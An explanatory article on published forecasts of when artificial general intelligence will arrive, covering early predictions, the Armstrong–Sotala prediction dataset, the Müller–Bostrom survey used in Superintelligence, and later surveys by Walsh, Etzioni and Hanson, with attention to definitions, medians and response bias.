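# AGI Timeline Estimates in the AI Risk Books and Researcher Interviews of 2014–2020

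## What a timeline estimate is, and how machines were dated before 2014

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as humans across most intellectual work. A timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach that or another stated level. Computer scientists have published such estimates since about 1950. Between 2014 and 2020, the estimates reached a much wider public through books on the risks of advanced AI and several collections of interviews and essays. Some authors gave dates, others passed on survey results, and a few explained why they would not name a year.

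The main books and collections are:

- Nick Bostrom, *Superintelligence* (2014): an Oxford philosopher on how machines might escape human control.
- Stuart Armstrong, *Smarter Than Us* (2014): a short primer by a colleague of Bostrom's.
- Murray Shanahan, *The Technological Singularity* (2015): a roboticist's introduction to the possible routes to human-level AI.
- John Brockman (editor), *What to Think About Machines That Think* (2015): scientists, philosophers and artists answer one question.
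- Max Tegmark, *Life 3.0* (2017): a physicist's tour of possible futures with AI.
- Martin Ford, *Architects of Intelligence* (2018): interviews with leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs.
- John Brockman (editor), *Possible Minds* (2019): essays on AI by scientists and other thinkers.
- Stuart Russell, *Human Compatible* (2019): a computer scientist's proposal for keeping AI under control.
- Toby Ord, *The Precipice* (2020): a philosopher's survey of threats to humanity's future, AI among them.
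- Brian Christian, *The Alignment Problem* (2020): a science writer's account of research on getting machines to do what people intend.

### Event, probability, date

A complete timeline estimate gives an event, a probability and a date. In *Architects of Intelligence*, for example, Ford (2018) asked each interviewee for the date by which AGI would be at least 50% likely. Most forecasts omit at least one of these, usually the probability. Someone who says that AI "will be here by 2040" could mean that this is as likely as not or that it is nearly certain.

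A timeline estimate needs its event defined as carefully as its number, because one person can give quite different dates for different events without contradiction. Besides AGI, forecasters have dated high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the survey term for human-level AI. Survey authors defined it in 2012–13 as AI that can do most human professions, and from 2016 as AI that can do every task. Forecasters have also dated the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people; superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually every field of thought; and transformative AI, which changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution whether or not it resembles a human mind.

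A forecaster's 50% date, or median, can differ from her expected date, which in statistics means the average. She might think AGI equally likely to arrive in 2030, 2040, 2070 or 2140. Half of her probability falls by 2040, so her estimate is "50% by 2040", but the average of the four years is 2070. If she changed 2140 to "never", the median would still be 2040 and there would be no average to compute. "Expected in 2040" also misleads in ordinary speech, because it suggests that she would be surprised to reach 2041 without AGI, when she gave that an even chance.

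Disagreement within a group of forecasters can also be mistaken for the uncertainty of each one. In 2011 the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford, asked guests at a conference for the years by which they gave human-level AI a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey*, a page by AI Impacts, a research project that studies past forecasts, reports the results. The middle half of the 50% dates ran from 2040 to 2080, and this forty-year spread measures how far the guests disagreed with each other. The median 10% date was 2028 and the median 90% date was 2150, so the typical guest was unsure across roughly 120 years, though these medians need not come from the same person. If every guest had given 2050 as the 50% date, the disagreement over that date would have vanished, but each guest would have been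 as unsure as before.

Probabilities deserve trust if they are well calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about seventy of the hundred days to which she gives a 70% chance of rain. Checking calibration takes many forecasts, but AGI can arrive for the first time only once. Superforecasters have a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions, but nobody knows how well their calibration carries over to AGI timelines. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the summary of a 2022 forecasting tournament, cautions that no one had yet evaluated superforecasters over such long ranges.

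### The early forecasts

Alan Turing made the first famous forecast in 1950. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, describe it as a 30% pass rate by the year 2000 on the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in typed conversation. Turing meant that the average judge would be wrong about three times in ten after five minutes of questions. He did not say how likely machines were to reach that 30% rate.

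Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, was bolder. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), he wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. This meant something close to the full automation of labour by 1985. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Three years later, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him in *Life* magazine as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human was three to eight years away. Minsky later disputed the quotation, but the 1967 prediction is in his own book, and it also failed on any ordinary reading of "generation".

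Early AI researchers are remembered for their optimistic public predictions, but the one early poll found longer timelines. Berke (2016), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a review essay on three AI books, writes that researchers in the 1970s also predicted human-level AI in twenty years, a horizon that keeps receding. This fits the public predictions in AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, though only six date from before 1980. All six are shorter than the thirty-year median for the full collection. The same page records a 1972 poll by the British AI researcher Donald Michie at a London lecture series, where the median answer from 63 respondents was fifty years. That figure is coarse, because Michie seems to have offered no option between twenty and fifty years.

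The inventor Ray Kurzweil's date of 2029 has lasted longest. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil extrapolated the falling price of computation to predict that a $1,000 machine would match the raw processing power of a brain around 2019. He allowed about another decade before computers would routinely pass credible versions of the Turing test. He backed the date with a public bet in 2002 and kept it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Armstrong and Sotala quote him calling the 2029 Turing test one of his "key (and consistent) predictions". *Artificial Intelligence Revolution 2* (2015), a very popular Wait But Why blog post, instead gave 2029 as the year in which computers reach AGI, which would require them to match humans across the board and not only pass for human in conversation.

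Armstrong and Sotala raise a useful objection to forecasts that predict AI from faster chips. They distinguish insight from "grind", which is progress that comes from steady work and money. Grind is fairly predictable, but insight is not. They point out that mathematicians seldom tried to predict when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had by then gone unproved for a century and a half. An extrapolation of computing power can therefore predict when AI will arrive only if its author also shows that no new insight is necessary, and Armstrong and Sotala found that step often missing. They do give Kurzweil credit for building a model at all, since many forecasters had relied only on their feelings.

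### Ninety-five predictions in a spreadsheet

Their larger contribution was to count past predictions. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, MIRI), Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, had searched the literature and gathered 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a timeline. Armstrong then reduced each timeline to a single year for human-level AI. He took the midpoint of a range, the 50% year where a forecaster gave one, and the median expert's answer where the source was a survey. If someone had dated only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged. The work was rough, and he was open about it. Armstrong notes in *AI timeline prediction data* that the list includes his own 2007 forecast of AI in 2207, which he filed under non-experts and no longer believed.

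Armstrong and Sotala expected experts to be bad at predicting when AI would arrive, because of what psychologists have found about expert judgment in general. It works best on repetitive tasks where the expert quickly learns whether a guess was right. An AI forecaster is predicting a unique event and usually gets no feedback during a whole career.

The data seemed to support this. Expert predictions often differed by fifty years. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) fell 16 to 25 years after the forecaster made them, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala's main conclusion was that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and from past failures. They also tested the joke that forecasters predict AI will arrive just before they die. The data didn't support it,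 since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The headline comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column separating the two groups. It instead had a column for how each person had reached the prediction, and exactly 62 rows were labelled "expert authority". An AI researcher who offered a model or an argument was therefore counted as a non-expert. Kurzweil and four others appeared in both groups, and Darrach, the *Life* journalist, counted as an expert. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction and attributed the error to a misunderstanding between him and Armstrong about his coding.

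The two middle columns below come from a new count by Armstrong, included in Grace's post, which sorts the forecasters by the work they did. The last column comes from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*. It covers statements made since 2000 and gives the median year by which people in each group seemed to think human-level AI was more likely than not to exist.

| Group | Predictions 10–25 years ahead | Predictions over 75 years ahead | Median year, since 2000 |
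|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2031 |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The groups differ by decades, but the samples are tiny. The last column is based on 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers and six people in each of the remaining groups. The difference also doesn't prove that the AGI researchers knew more, because people who think AGI is close are more likely to go and work on it.

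AI Impacts found a separate flaw in the comparison with failed predictions. A forecast could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed, so the failed forecasts were bound to be mostly ones made early and with short horizons. A 1990 forecast of AI in 2040, for example, could not yet have failed. In a direct comparison, which is fairer, predictions from before and after 2000 had horizons of about the same length.

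The cluster of predictions at 15 to 25 years survived the correction in a weaker form. AI Impacts thinks there is only weak evidence that forecasters chose this distance because it was close enough to be exciting and too far off to embarrass them. There is also an innocent explanation. Suppose a forecaster believes that AGI has a 3% chance of arriving in any given year. Her 50% date will be 23 years away in 1970, and if AGI hasn't arrived by 2010, it will be 23 years away again. Her logic is sound, but she can fairly be criticized for learning nothing from forty years of research.

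AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* cut the 95 predictions to 65 by removing duplicates, survey summaries and other doubtful entries, then compared them with surveys of similar people. The dates in the surveys were about a decade later, perhaps because people who volunteer a date in public tend to have a surprising one.

Armstrong drew on this work in *Smarter Than Us*, where he wrote that people had been predicting AI within fifteen to twenty-five years ever since the field began at the Dartmouth conference of 1956, and that none of those predictions had come true. He used the record to warn against confidence in any date. This was a lucky choice of evidence, because the clustering of predictions in that range is the part of the 2012 study that held up. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) still repeated the supposed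 equality of experts and non-experts, which Grace corrected two years later.

### Barrat's poll

The documentary filmmaker James Barrat took a more direct route for *Our Final Invention* (2013), and asked people who were trying to build AGI. Barrat and Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher, emailed a two-question survey to participants after the AGI-11 conference in 2011. Sixty replied, out of more than 200 registrations, according to Mills, in *AGI-11 survey*. The timeline question asked when AGI "(however I define it)" would be effectively implemented. Wait But Why gives the shares:

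| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 42% |
| 2030–2049 | 25% |
| 2050–2099 | 20% |
| After 2100 | 10% |
| Never | 2% |

Two thirds of respondents expected AGI before 2050, but the question let each of them decide what counted as AGI and did not specify a probability. Someone who gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2060 could truthfully have ticked either of two boxes, and many respondents used the comment form to complain about the design. The respondents also belonged to one of the two most optimistic groups in the table of public predictions. An earlier poll of 21 participants at the same conference series specified an event and asked for probabilities. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives median dates of 2020, 2040 and 2075 for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that AI would pass a Turing test.

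Barrat's publisher advertised the book with the claim that AI could match human intelligence "in as little as a decade". His own argument depended less on the date. According to Berke, Barrat held that any probability above zero obliged people to take the danger seriously, given what they stood to lose. Bostrom, whose book appeared the following year, wanted better numbers, and he and the philosopher Vincent Müller had already begun to collect them. They gave each respondent a written definition and asked for a date for each of three probabilities.

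## The expert survey behind Superintelligence (2012–2014)

Müller and Bostrom emailed a questionnaire to about 550 people between November 2012 and the spring of 2013, and published the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They told recipients that Bostrom would use the answers in a forthcoming book. The table of arrival dates in the first chapter of *Superintelligence* comes from this survey, but it omits much of what is in the paper, including how many people answered "never".

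### Four groups and one definition

They chose four groups with quite different attitudes to AI:

- PT-AI: 88 people who had attended "Philosophy and Theory of AI", a conference that Müller organized in Thessaloniki in 2011. Most were theorists who did no technical work, and many were wary of large claims about progress. Of these, 43 replied (49%).
- AGI: 111 people who attended two conferences on AGI in Oxford in December 2012. Müller and Bostrom organized one and hosted the other, and announced the poll there. Of these, 72 replied (65%).
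- EETN: the 250 or so members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers. Müller and Bostrom could reach them only through a mailing list, and 26 replied (10%).
- TOP100: the 100 most-cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft Academic Search in May 2013. They were older than the average academic, and many worked in the United States. Of these, 29 replied.

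The survey received 170 replies, a response rate of 31%. Slightly fewer people took part, because anyone who belonged to two groups filled in the questionnaire once but was counted in both. Computer scientists supplied 107 of the replies and philosophers 20.

The questionnaire began by defining high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Müller and Bostrom coined the term for the survey because they thought that "artificial general intelligence" or "singularity" would tie it to particular camps, and that "human-level" was vague and put some experts off. One recipient objected that nobody could say what a typical human is, but eventually answered. Müller and Bostrom later wished they had explained "most", which could mean most kinds of profession or the professions in which most people work. The two readings differ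 greatly because a few jobs, such as driving and selling, employ a great many people, while a full list of professions consists largely of specialist jobs.

Respondents then had to assume "that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" and give the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that HLMI would exist. They could choose any year from 2012 to 5000 or tick "never". The assumption makes every date a little earlier than it would be in a forecast without it. For example, a respondent who gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2040 if science continues undisturbed, but also sees a 10% chance of a war or collapse that would rule it out by then, has an overall probability of 45% for 2040.

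Before giving dates, respondents chose which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, a question included partly to make them think about what HLMI would involve. Cognitive science was the most common choice at 48%, compared with 40% for artificial neural networks, the basis of today's leading systems. About 18% chose "No method will ever contribute to this aim", but only 4% answered "never" for the 50% date. Some respondents seem to have ruled out HLMI in one answer and then given a date for it, which is a good reason not to treat the dates as precise.

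### The answers

The table gives the median date for each group, with the mean in brackets.

| Group | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 2023 (2043) | 2048 (2092) | 2080 (2247) |
| AGI | 2022 (2033) | 2040 (2073) | 2065 (2130) |
| EETN | 2020 (2033) | 2050 (2097) | 2093 (2292) |
| TOP100 | 2024 (2034) | 2050 (2072) | 2070 (2168) |
| Combined | 2022 (2036) | 2040 (2081) | 2075 (2183) |

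The means are much later than the medians because respondents could give dates as late as 5000 but no earlier than 2012. A single respondent who gave 5000 as a 90% date would add about twenty years to the combined mean and hardly move the median, so the median is the better guide to what a typical respondent thought.

Neither figure includes the people who ticked "never". Two people did so for the 10% date (1.2%), seven for the 50% date (4.1%) and 28 for the 90% date (16.5%). Leaving them out makes little difference to the 50% date but matters for the 90% date. The 90% median of 2075 is the middle of the 142 answers that named a year, around the 71st in order. If "never" counts as later than any year, the middle of all 170 answers is around the 85th, which is probably later than 2075.

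The combined 50% date is 2040, the same as the AGI group's, while the other three groups gave 2048, 2050 and 2050. The AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 replies, more than any other group, and pulled the combined date towards its own. Without that group, the combined date would have been between 2048 and 2050, because the median of pooled groups always lies between their lowest and highest medians. Müller and Bostrom seem to have been aware of this, since they summarize the finding as "2040-50".

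Two sources give the wrong dates for the most-cited researchers, the TOP100 group. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* lists 2022, 2040 and 2075, which are the dates for all groups combined. The page cites Bostrom's book, but the 2016 paperback and the paper both give 2024, 2050 and 2070. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a set of notes for a 2014 online reading group, contains the same error. The error makes the TOP100 group look ten years more optimistic than it was and hides the fact that the AGI researchers were the outliers.

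Müller and Bostrom also asked how likely it was that superintelligence, meaning machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions, would exist within two years and within thirty years of HLMI. The overall medians were 10% and 75%. The groups differed more on this question than on HLMI itself. The median for thirty years was 90% in the AGI group, 60% in PT-AI, 55% in EETN and 50% among the top-cited researchers in TOP100.

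### What Bostrom did with the numbers

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) printed the medians for all four groups and the combined sample, but changed what HLMI stands for to "human-level machine intelligence", a phrase he and Müller had kept out of the definition for fear of putting people off. The definition stayed the same, but a reader who skims the table will probably picture something more like a human mind than a machine that can do most jobs.

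Bostrom told readers to take the figures with "some grains of salt", because the samples were small and might not represent experts in general. He added that the figures agreed with other surveys, which is only partly true. They match the polls at AGI conferences and at his own institute's conference, but not a vote held in 2006 at Dartmouth College, during the field's fiftieth anniversary celebration. The organizers had asked for the earliest date at which machines could simulate learning "and every other aspect of human intelligence". Müller had been there, and he and Bostrom were the first to publish the results. Of 123 votes, 41% were for more than fifty years and another 41% for never. Simulating every aspect of intelligence is harder than doing most jobs, which may explain part of the gap, and the audience included students and theorists. Still, this gathering of prominent AI researchers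 was far more sceptical than any group in Bostrom's table.

Bostrom's other support came from a set of published interviews with about two dozen researchers. He quoted Nils Nilsson, a veteran of the field who had written a history of it, who gave 2030, 2050 and 2100 as his 10%, 50% and 90% dates. Bostrom thought these "quite representative of many experts", but they were later than most in the interviews. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* lists the interview medians as 2025, 2035 and 2070, so Nilsson's 50% date was fifteen years later than the median and his 90% date thirty years later. Many of the interviewees may have been AGI enthusiasts, in which case Nilsson's dates could still be representative of the field as a whole, but the interviews alone are not evidence of this.

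Bostrom himself wrote that the survey medians "do not have enough probability mass on later arrival dates". A 10% chance of no HLMI by 2075, or even by 2100, seemed too low to him, even if science suffered no great disruption. Some of the missing probability was in the survey answers, but the 90% median left out the 28 people who ticked "never". His objection applies most strongly to the TOP100, whose 50% and 90% medians are only twenty years apart.

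Bostrom gave two reasons to distrust researchers' predictions, one suggesting they were too pessimistic and the other too optimistic. People who declared that machines would never do some task had repeatedly been wrong, and chess turned out to need only a surprisingly simple program. But researchers had also underestimated how hard it is to make a system work reliably in the real world and overestimated their own favourite technique. If the second error is more common, as Bostrom thought, forecasts should move later, which fits his correction to the survey.

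In the same chapter, Bostrom gave no 50% date of his own. He drew from the surveys the "weak conclusion" that HLMI had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century, and a non-trivial chance of arriving considerably sooner or much later. This is consistent with a 50% chance by 2050 and 80% by 2100, but also with 35% and 65% by those dates. So it is a mistake to say that Bostrom predicted human-level AI for 2040, and the book's argument did not depend on any such date.

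*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) argued for believing that superhuman AI would exist within the first third of the twenty-first century, or by about 2033. By 2014 Bostrom was more cautious, and thought that even the experts' dates left too little room for delay. But he thought superintelligence was more likely to follow soon after HLMI than the experts did.

### Who didn't answer

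With a response rate of 31%, the survey may have missed many people who think HLMI is impossible or a muddled idea, since they had little reason to estimate a date for it. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and one of AI's best-known critics, had given a keynote talk at the Thessaloniki conference. He refused to take part in what he called "such a biased questionnaire" and said that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. Müller and Bostrom had tried to encourage sceptics to respond, and their letter to the top-cited authors asked for a reply "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". But the same letter said the answers would appear in *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, and sceptics might not have wanted to contribute to a book with that title.

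To check whether non-respondents held different views, they picked 28 at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and pressed them by personal email to answer. Three did. The two from TOP100 expected HLMI much sooner than their colleagues, with an average 50% date of about 2025. The one from PT-AI gave a 50% date 55 years later than the group's median, but nine years earlier than its mean.

Müller and Bostrom concluded from this that they had found no support for the idea that non-respondents expected later dates. That is accurate but shows little. The comparison with the PT-AI mean is weak because a few extremely late answers had inflated that mean, and compared with the median this person was a sceptic. More importantly, 25 of the 28 still did not respond. People who still don't respond after three emails and a personal plea may well differ from those who eventually do, and Dreyfus was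 the clearest example of someone no reminder would have persuaded.

The 31% response rate was not bad for the field. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* puts the response rates of two later and larger surveys of AI researchers at 21% in 2016 and 17% in 2022. But the 31% is an average across groups with very different response rates. In the TOP100 group, 71 of the 100 people did not respond. About half of them would have had to answer 2050 or earlier for the group's 50% date to stay the same, and nobody knows whether they would have.

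In a 2016 review, Open Philanthropy, which funds work on risks from AI, nevertheless judged the TOP100 poll to be the only survey without the main flaws it had found in the others. It recommended repeating the poll every three to five years, with more effort to get replies and perhaps with the top 300 authors. Preferring this poll seems right. If a single date is needed for what leading AI researchers thought in 2013, it should be 2050, not 2040, with a note that it rests on answers from 29 people.

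### The weight of the AGI group

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, made the objection about enthusiasts most directly. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) pointed out that the largest group in the survey had chosen to work on AGI, and that they were also the most eager to reply and gave earlier dates than the rest. Most AI researchers build programs for narrow tasks such as playing Go or reading mammograms. Walsh guessed that they would be more cautious, and in January and February 2017 he surveyed them using the same definition of HLMI and the same three probabilities.

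His AI experts were 200 authors from two leading conferences, and his 101 robotics experts came from a major robotics conference and the robotics society of the IEEE, an engineering association. For comparison, he polled 548 readers of *The Conversation*, a news site written by academics, through a link in an article about a poker-playing program.

| Respondents | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
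|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, combined | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Müller and Bostrom, TOP100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Walsh, AI experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Walsh, robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Walsh, non-experts | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

The experts' 50% dates were more than twenty years later than the combined figure in *Superintelligence*, even though deep learning had made famous advances in the meantime, which Walsh had thought might bring the dates forward. He also noticed that the earlier survey's respondents had answered much as his newspaper readers did, at least for the 10% and 50% dates.

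The AGI group can't be the whole explanation, however, because the TOP100 had no special concentration of AGI enthusiasts and its 50% date was still eleven years earlier than that of Walsh's AI experts. The design of Walsh's questionnaire may also have had an effect. His respondents judged whether machines were likely to take over each of 70 occupations within two decades before they reached the question about HLMI. Thinking about what those jobs involve may have made them slower to say that a machine would soon do most of them.

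As with the public predictions, the AGI group's early dates may not reflect bias. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* estimates from those predictions that selection for optimism could shift the median by a few decades at most. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the gap was smaller, at eight to ten years. Removing the AGI researchers therefore makes the famous date about a decade later, and the remaining difference from Walsh's result must have another cause.

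### Etzioni's challenge

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, suspected much the same as Walsh and got his answers first. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that in March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous poll on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers it had honoured for long and significant contributions. Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked one question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

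Eighty fellows (41%) replied, including Geoffrey Hinton, Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig. None chose "in the next 10 years". Six (7.5%) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25%) chose never.

Etzioni published the results that September in *MIT Technology Review*, under a title saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He combined the last two answers and said that 92.5% of experts placed superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon". BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* reprints a few of the comments that some fellows had sent. One wrote, "Way, way, way more than 25 years. Centuries most likely. But not never." Another called Bostrom a professional scaremonger and compared him to Donald Trump.

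Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had asked only about a date, not about a threat to humanity, and had then treated a distant date as a sign that the fellows were unworried. Müller and Bostrom had asked about the threat, and more than half of their TOP100 respondents gave at least a 15% chance that HLMI would turn out badly or catastrophically for humanity. Russell had taken part in Etzioni's poll and ticked "more than 25 years", yet he was very worried. Dafoe and Russell argued that, by Etzioni's logic, people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

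They also held that the two surveys agreed about dates, and the numbers mostly support this. Twenty-five years from the poll was 2041, nine years before the TOP100's 50% date for HLMI, and superintelligence was expected to take longer still. A typical member of the TOP100 would therefore have had to tick "more than 25 years". That answer covered both a fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 and one who expected it in several centuries. Walsh found the answers similar to the earlier survey's if Etzioni's question is read as asking for a 90% date, but he thought the question too ambiguous to support many conclusions.

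Dafoe and Russell joked that the headline could as easily have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligent AI was inevitable. That would have been no fairer than the original headline. A fellow who thought superintelligence was 60% likely to arrive someday had no better option than "more than 25 years", so choosing it didn't mean they thought superintelligence was inevitable.

Etzioni was less dismissive in person than in print. He told Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about on a scale of fifty or a hundred years, which is not far from Bostrom's range. In a response that November, he apologized for quoting the comparison with Trump but maintained that the poll had supplied useful data.

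He had a point about the share who answered "never". A quarter of the fellows gave that answer, compared with 4% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents for the 50% date and 16.5% for the 90% date. Superintelligence is harder to achieve than HLMI, so some of those fellows may have expected machines to do most jobs but never become superintelligent. But we would also expect this gap if people like Dreyfus had thrown the earlier questionnaire away. Müller and Bostrom published "never" figures only for the four groups combined, and separate figures for the TOP100 would help to decide between these explanations.

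## Estimates in the books of 2015–2017

Most of the books that followed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discussed dates less than it did. Murray Shanahan preferred to explore scenarios, John Brockman's contributors mostly answered a different question, and Max Tegmark used a poll mainly to show that experts disagree. The exception was Robin Hanson, whose estimate, based on evidence he had collected himself, was centuries later than the survey medians.

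### Shanahan and the Edge essays

The "singularity" in the title of Shanahan's *The Technological Singularity* (2015) is the point at which AI, enhanced biological intelligence, or both overtake ordinary humans. Penguin Random House writes in its description of the book that some theorists expect this around mid-century, but that Shanahan aimed to investigate a range of scenarios rather than make predictions. He had, however, already given Hanson an estimate of progress in his own field that implied a very late date.

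Brockman's *What to Think About Machines That Think* (2015) began when his website, Edge, asked its contributors that year what they thought about thinking machines. Nearly 200 public intellectuals replied, according to MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*. Edge did not ask when such machines would arrive, so anyone who discussed timing did so unprompted.

In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Bostrom wrote that machines would probably overtake human thinking one day, but that there was "little information about how far we are from that point". He recommended a broad probability distribution over arrival dates for superintelligence. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) had taken the same position but also included survey figures.

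The astronomer Martin Rees wrote that cautious people thought in terms of centuries, not decades, though he considered either very short compared with the time evolution takes. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, saw no obstacle in principle to thinking machines but did not expect them anytime soon. It is unclear whether Marcus and Bostrom disagreed, because Bostrom's broad distribution leaves plenty of room for late dates, and "not anytime soon" could mean 2040 to one reader and 2100 to another.

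### Tegmark and the Puerto Rico poll

Tegmark reported a poll on when human-level AI would be at least 50% likely. AI researchers answered it in January 2015 at a conference in Puerto Rico held by the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded. According to the Institute's website, the median answer was 2045, and some researchers guessed hundreds of years or more.

In *Life 3.0* (2017), Tegmark treated the spread as the main finding, and in his table of myths about AI he rejected the claims that superintelligence by 2100 is inevitable and that it is impossible. That was a sensible use of the poll. The Puerto Rico attendees had accepted an invitation to discuss the future of AI and its risks, so they may have differed from AI researchers in general, much as the AGI group did in Müller and Bostrom's survey. The website doesn't give the number of respondents. The poll is decent evidence that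 this group's typical guess was around the middle of the century, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish 2045 from, say, 2055.

### Hanson's two timelines

Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had been an AI researcher at Lockheed and NASA from 1985 to 1993. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) is about brain emulations, or "ems". Engineers would make an em by scanning a particular human brain in fine detail and running a model of it on a computer. The em would think and behave as that person does. Hanson expected the first ems within the next century or so. He also expected that ordinary AI, which people write or train without copying a brain, would be less than halfway to human level when they appeared.

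The book therefore contains two timelines, which are easy to confuse. The estimate of two to four centuries, from the discussion of AI in chapter 4, "Assumptions", is for ordinary AI. But an em that could do most human jobs would meet Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI, which does not specify how the machine is built. Hanson's estimate for HLMI as they define it is thus about a century.

The estimate of two to four centuries for ordinary AI assumed that progress continued at its existing rate, but he expected ems to speed it up. He reckoned that the world economy doubles about every fifteen years, so three centuries contain twenty doublings. If ems arrived halfway through and the economy then doubled every month, the remaining ten doublings would take ten months. Ordinary AI would then reach human level in about 150 years. The ems, running much faster than humans, would experience those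 ten months as many lifetimes.

### From 5% to four centuries

The estimate began at a conference on uncertainty in AI in August 2012. Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, asked himself what share of the distance from its starting point to human-level ability his area had covered in twenty years. He guessed 5–10%, with no noticeable acceleration. A few colleagues who had also been in the field for twenty years roughly agreed. Over the next five years he asked other experts he met the same question. He told them to judge their subfield as people had conceived it twenty years earlier, because they might otherwise have redrawn its boundaries around whatever had since succeeded.

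If a subfield has covered 5% of the distance to human-level ability in 20 years, the full distance would take 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 years at that rate, leaving 380. At 10%, it would take 200 years, leaving 180. In the book, Hanson estimated that half of the subfields would reach human level in two to four centuries. He thought a broadly capable AI would probably take longer, because it would need human-level ability in most of them.

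The table applies the same arithmetic to some of the individual answers.

| Year | Expert | Subfield | Share covered in 20 years | Pace | Implied date for human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | Steady | 2392 |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | Steady | 2192 |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | Not recorded | 2093 |
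| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | After 3990 |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 2195 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last five years | 2196 |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last five years | 2396 |

Two experts said that constraint satisfaction programs, which search for solutions that meet a set of conditions, had matched or passed human ability twenty years earlier. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* calculates a median date of 2392 from Hanson's full set of about fifteen experts, the same date that an answer of 5% in 2012 implies.

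If an expert says 5% instead of 10%, the estimated date moves by two centuries. Yet nobody has a unit for measuring the distance to human-level analogical reasoning, and few people could defend one figure over the other.

### Why the two questions disagree

Hanson asked Shanahan for his estimate in December 2012 at the AGI conference in Oxford, one of the two where Müller and Bostrom recruited the AGI group for their survey. That group's median 50% date was 2040, while Shanahan's 10% implies 2192 for his own subfield. They were answering different questions, but that seems unlikely to explain all of the roughly 150-year gap.

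Hanson thought his question was the better one. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, he argued that people who consider AI in general think abstractly, trust simple theories and forget messy details. He said a researcher asked about the problems she has worked on for twenty years will remember every remaining obstacle. He compared the two questions to asking someone whether they will have a happy marriage and asking whether their current relationship will get through next week.

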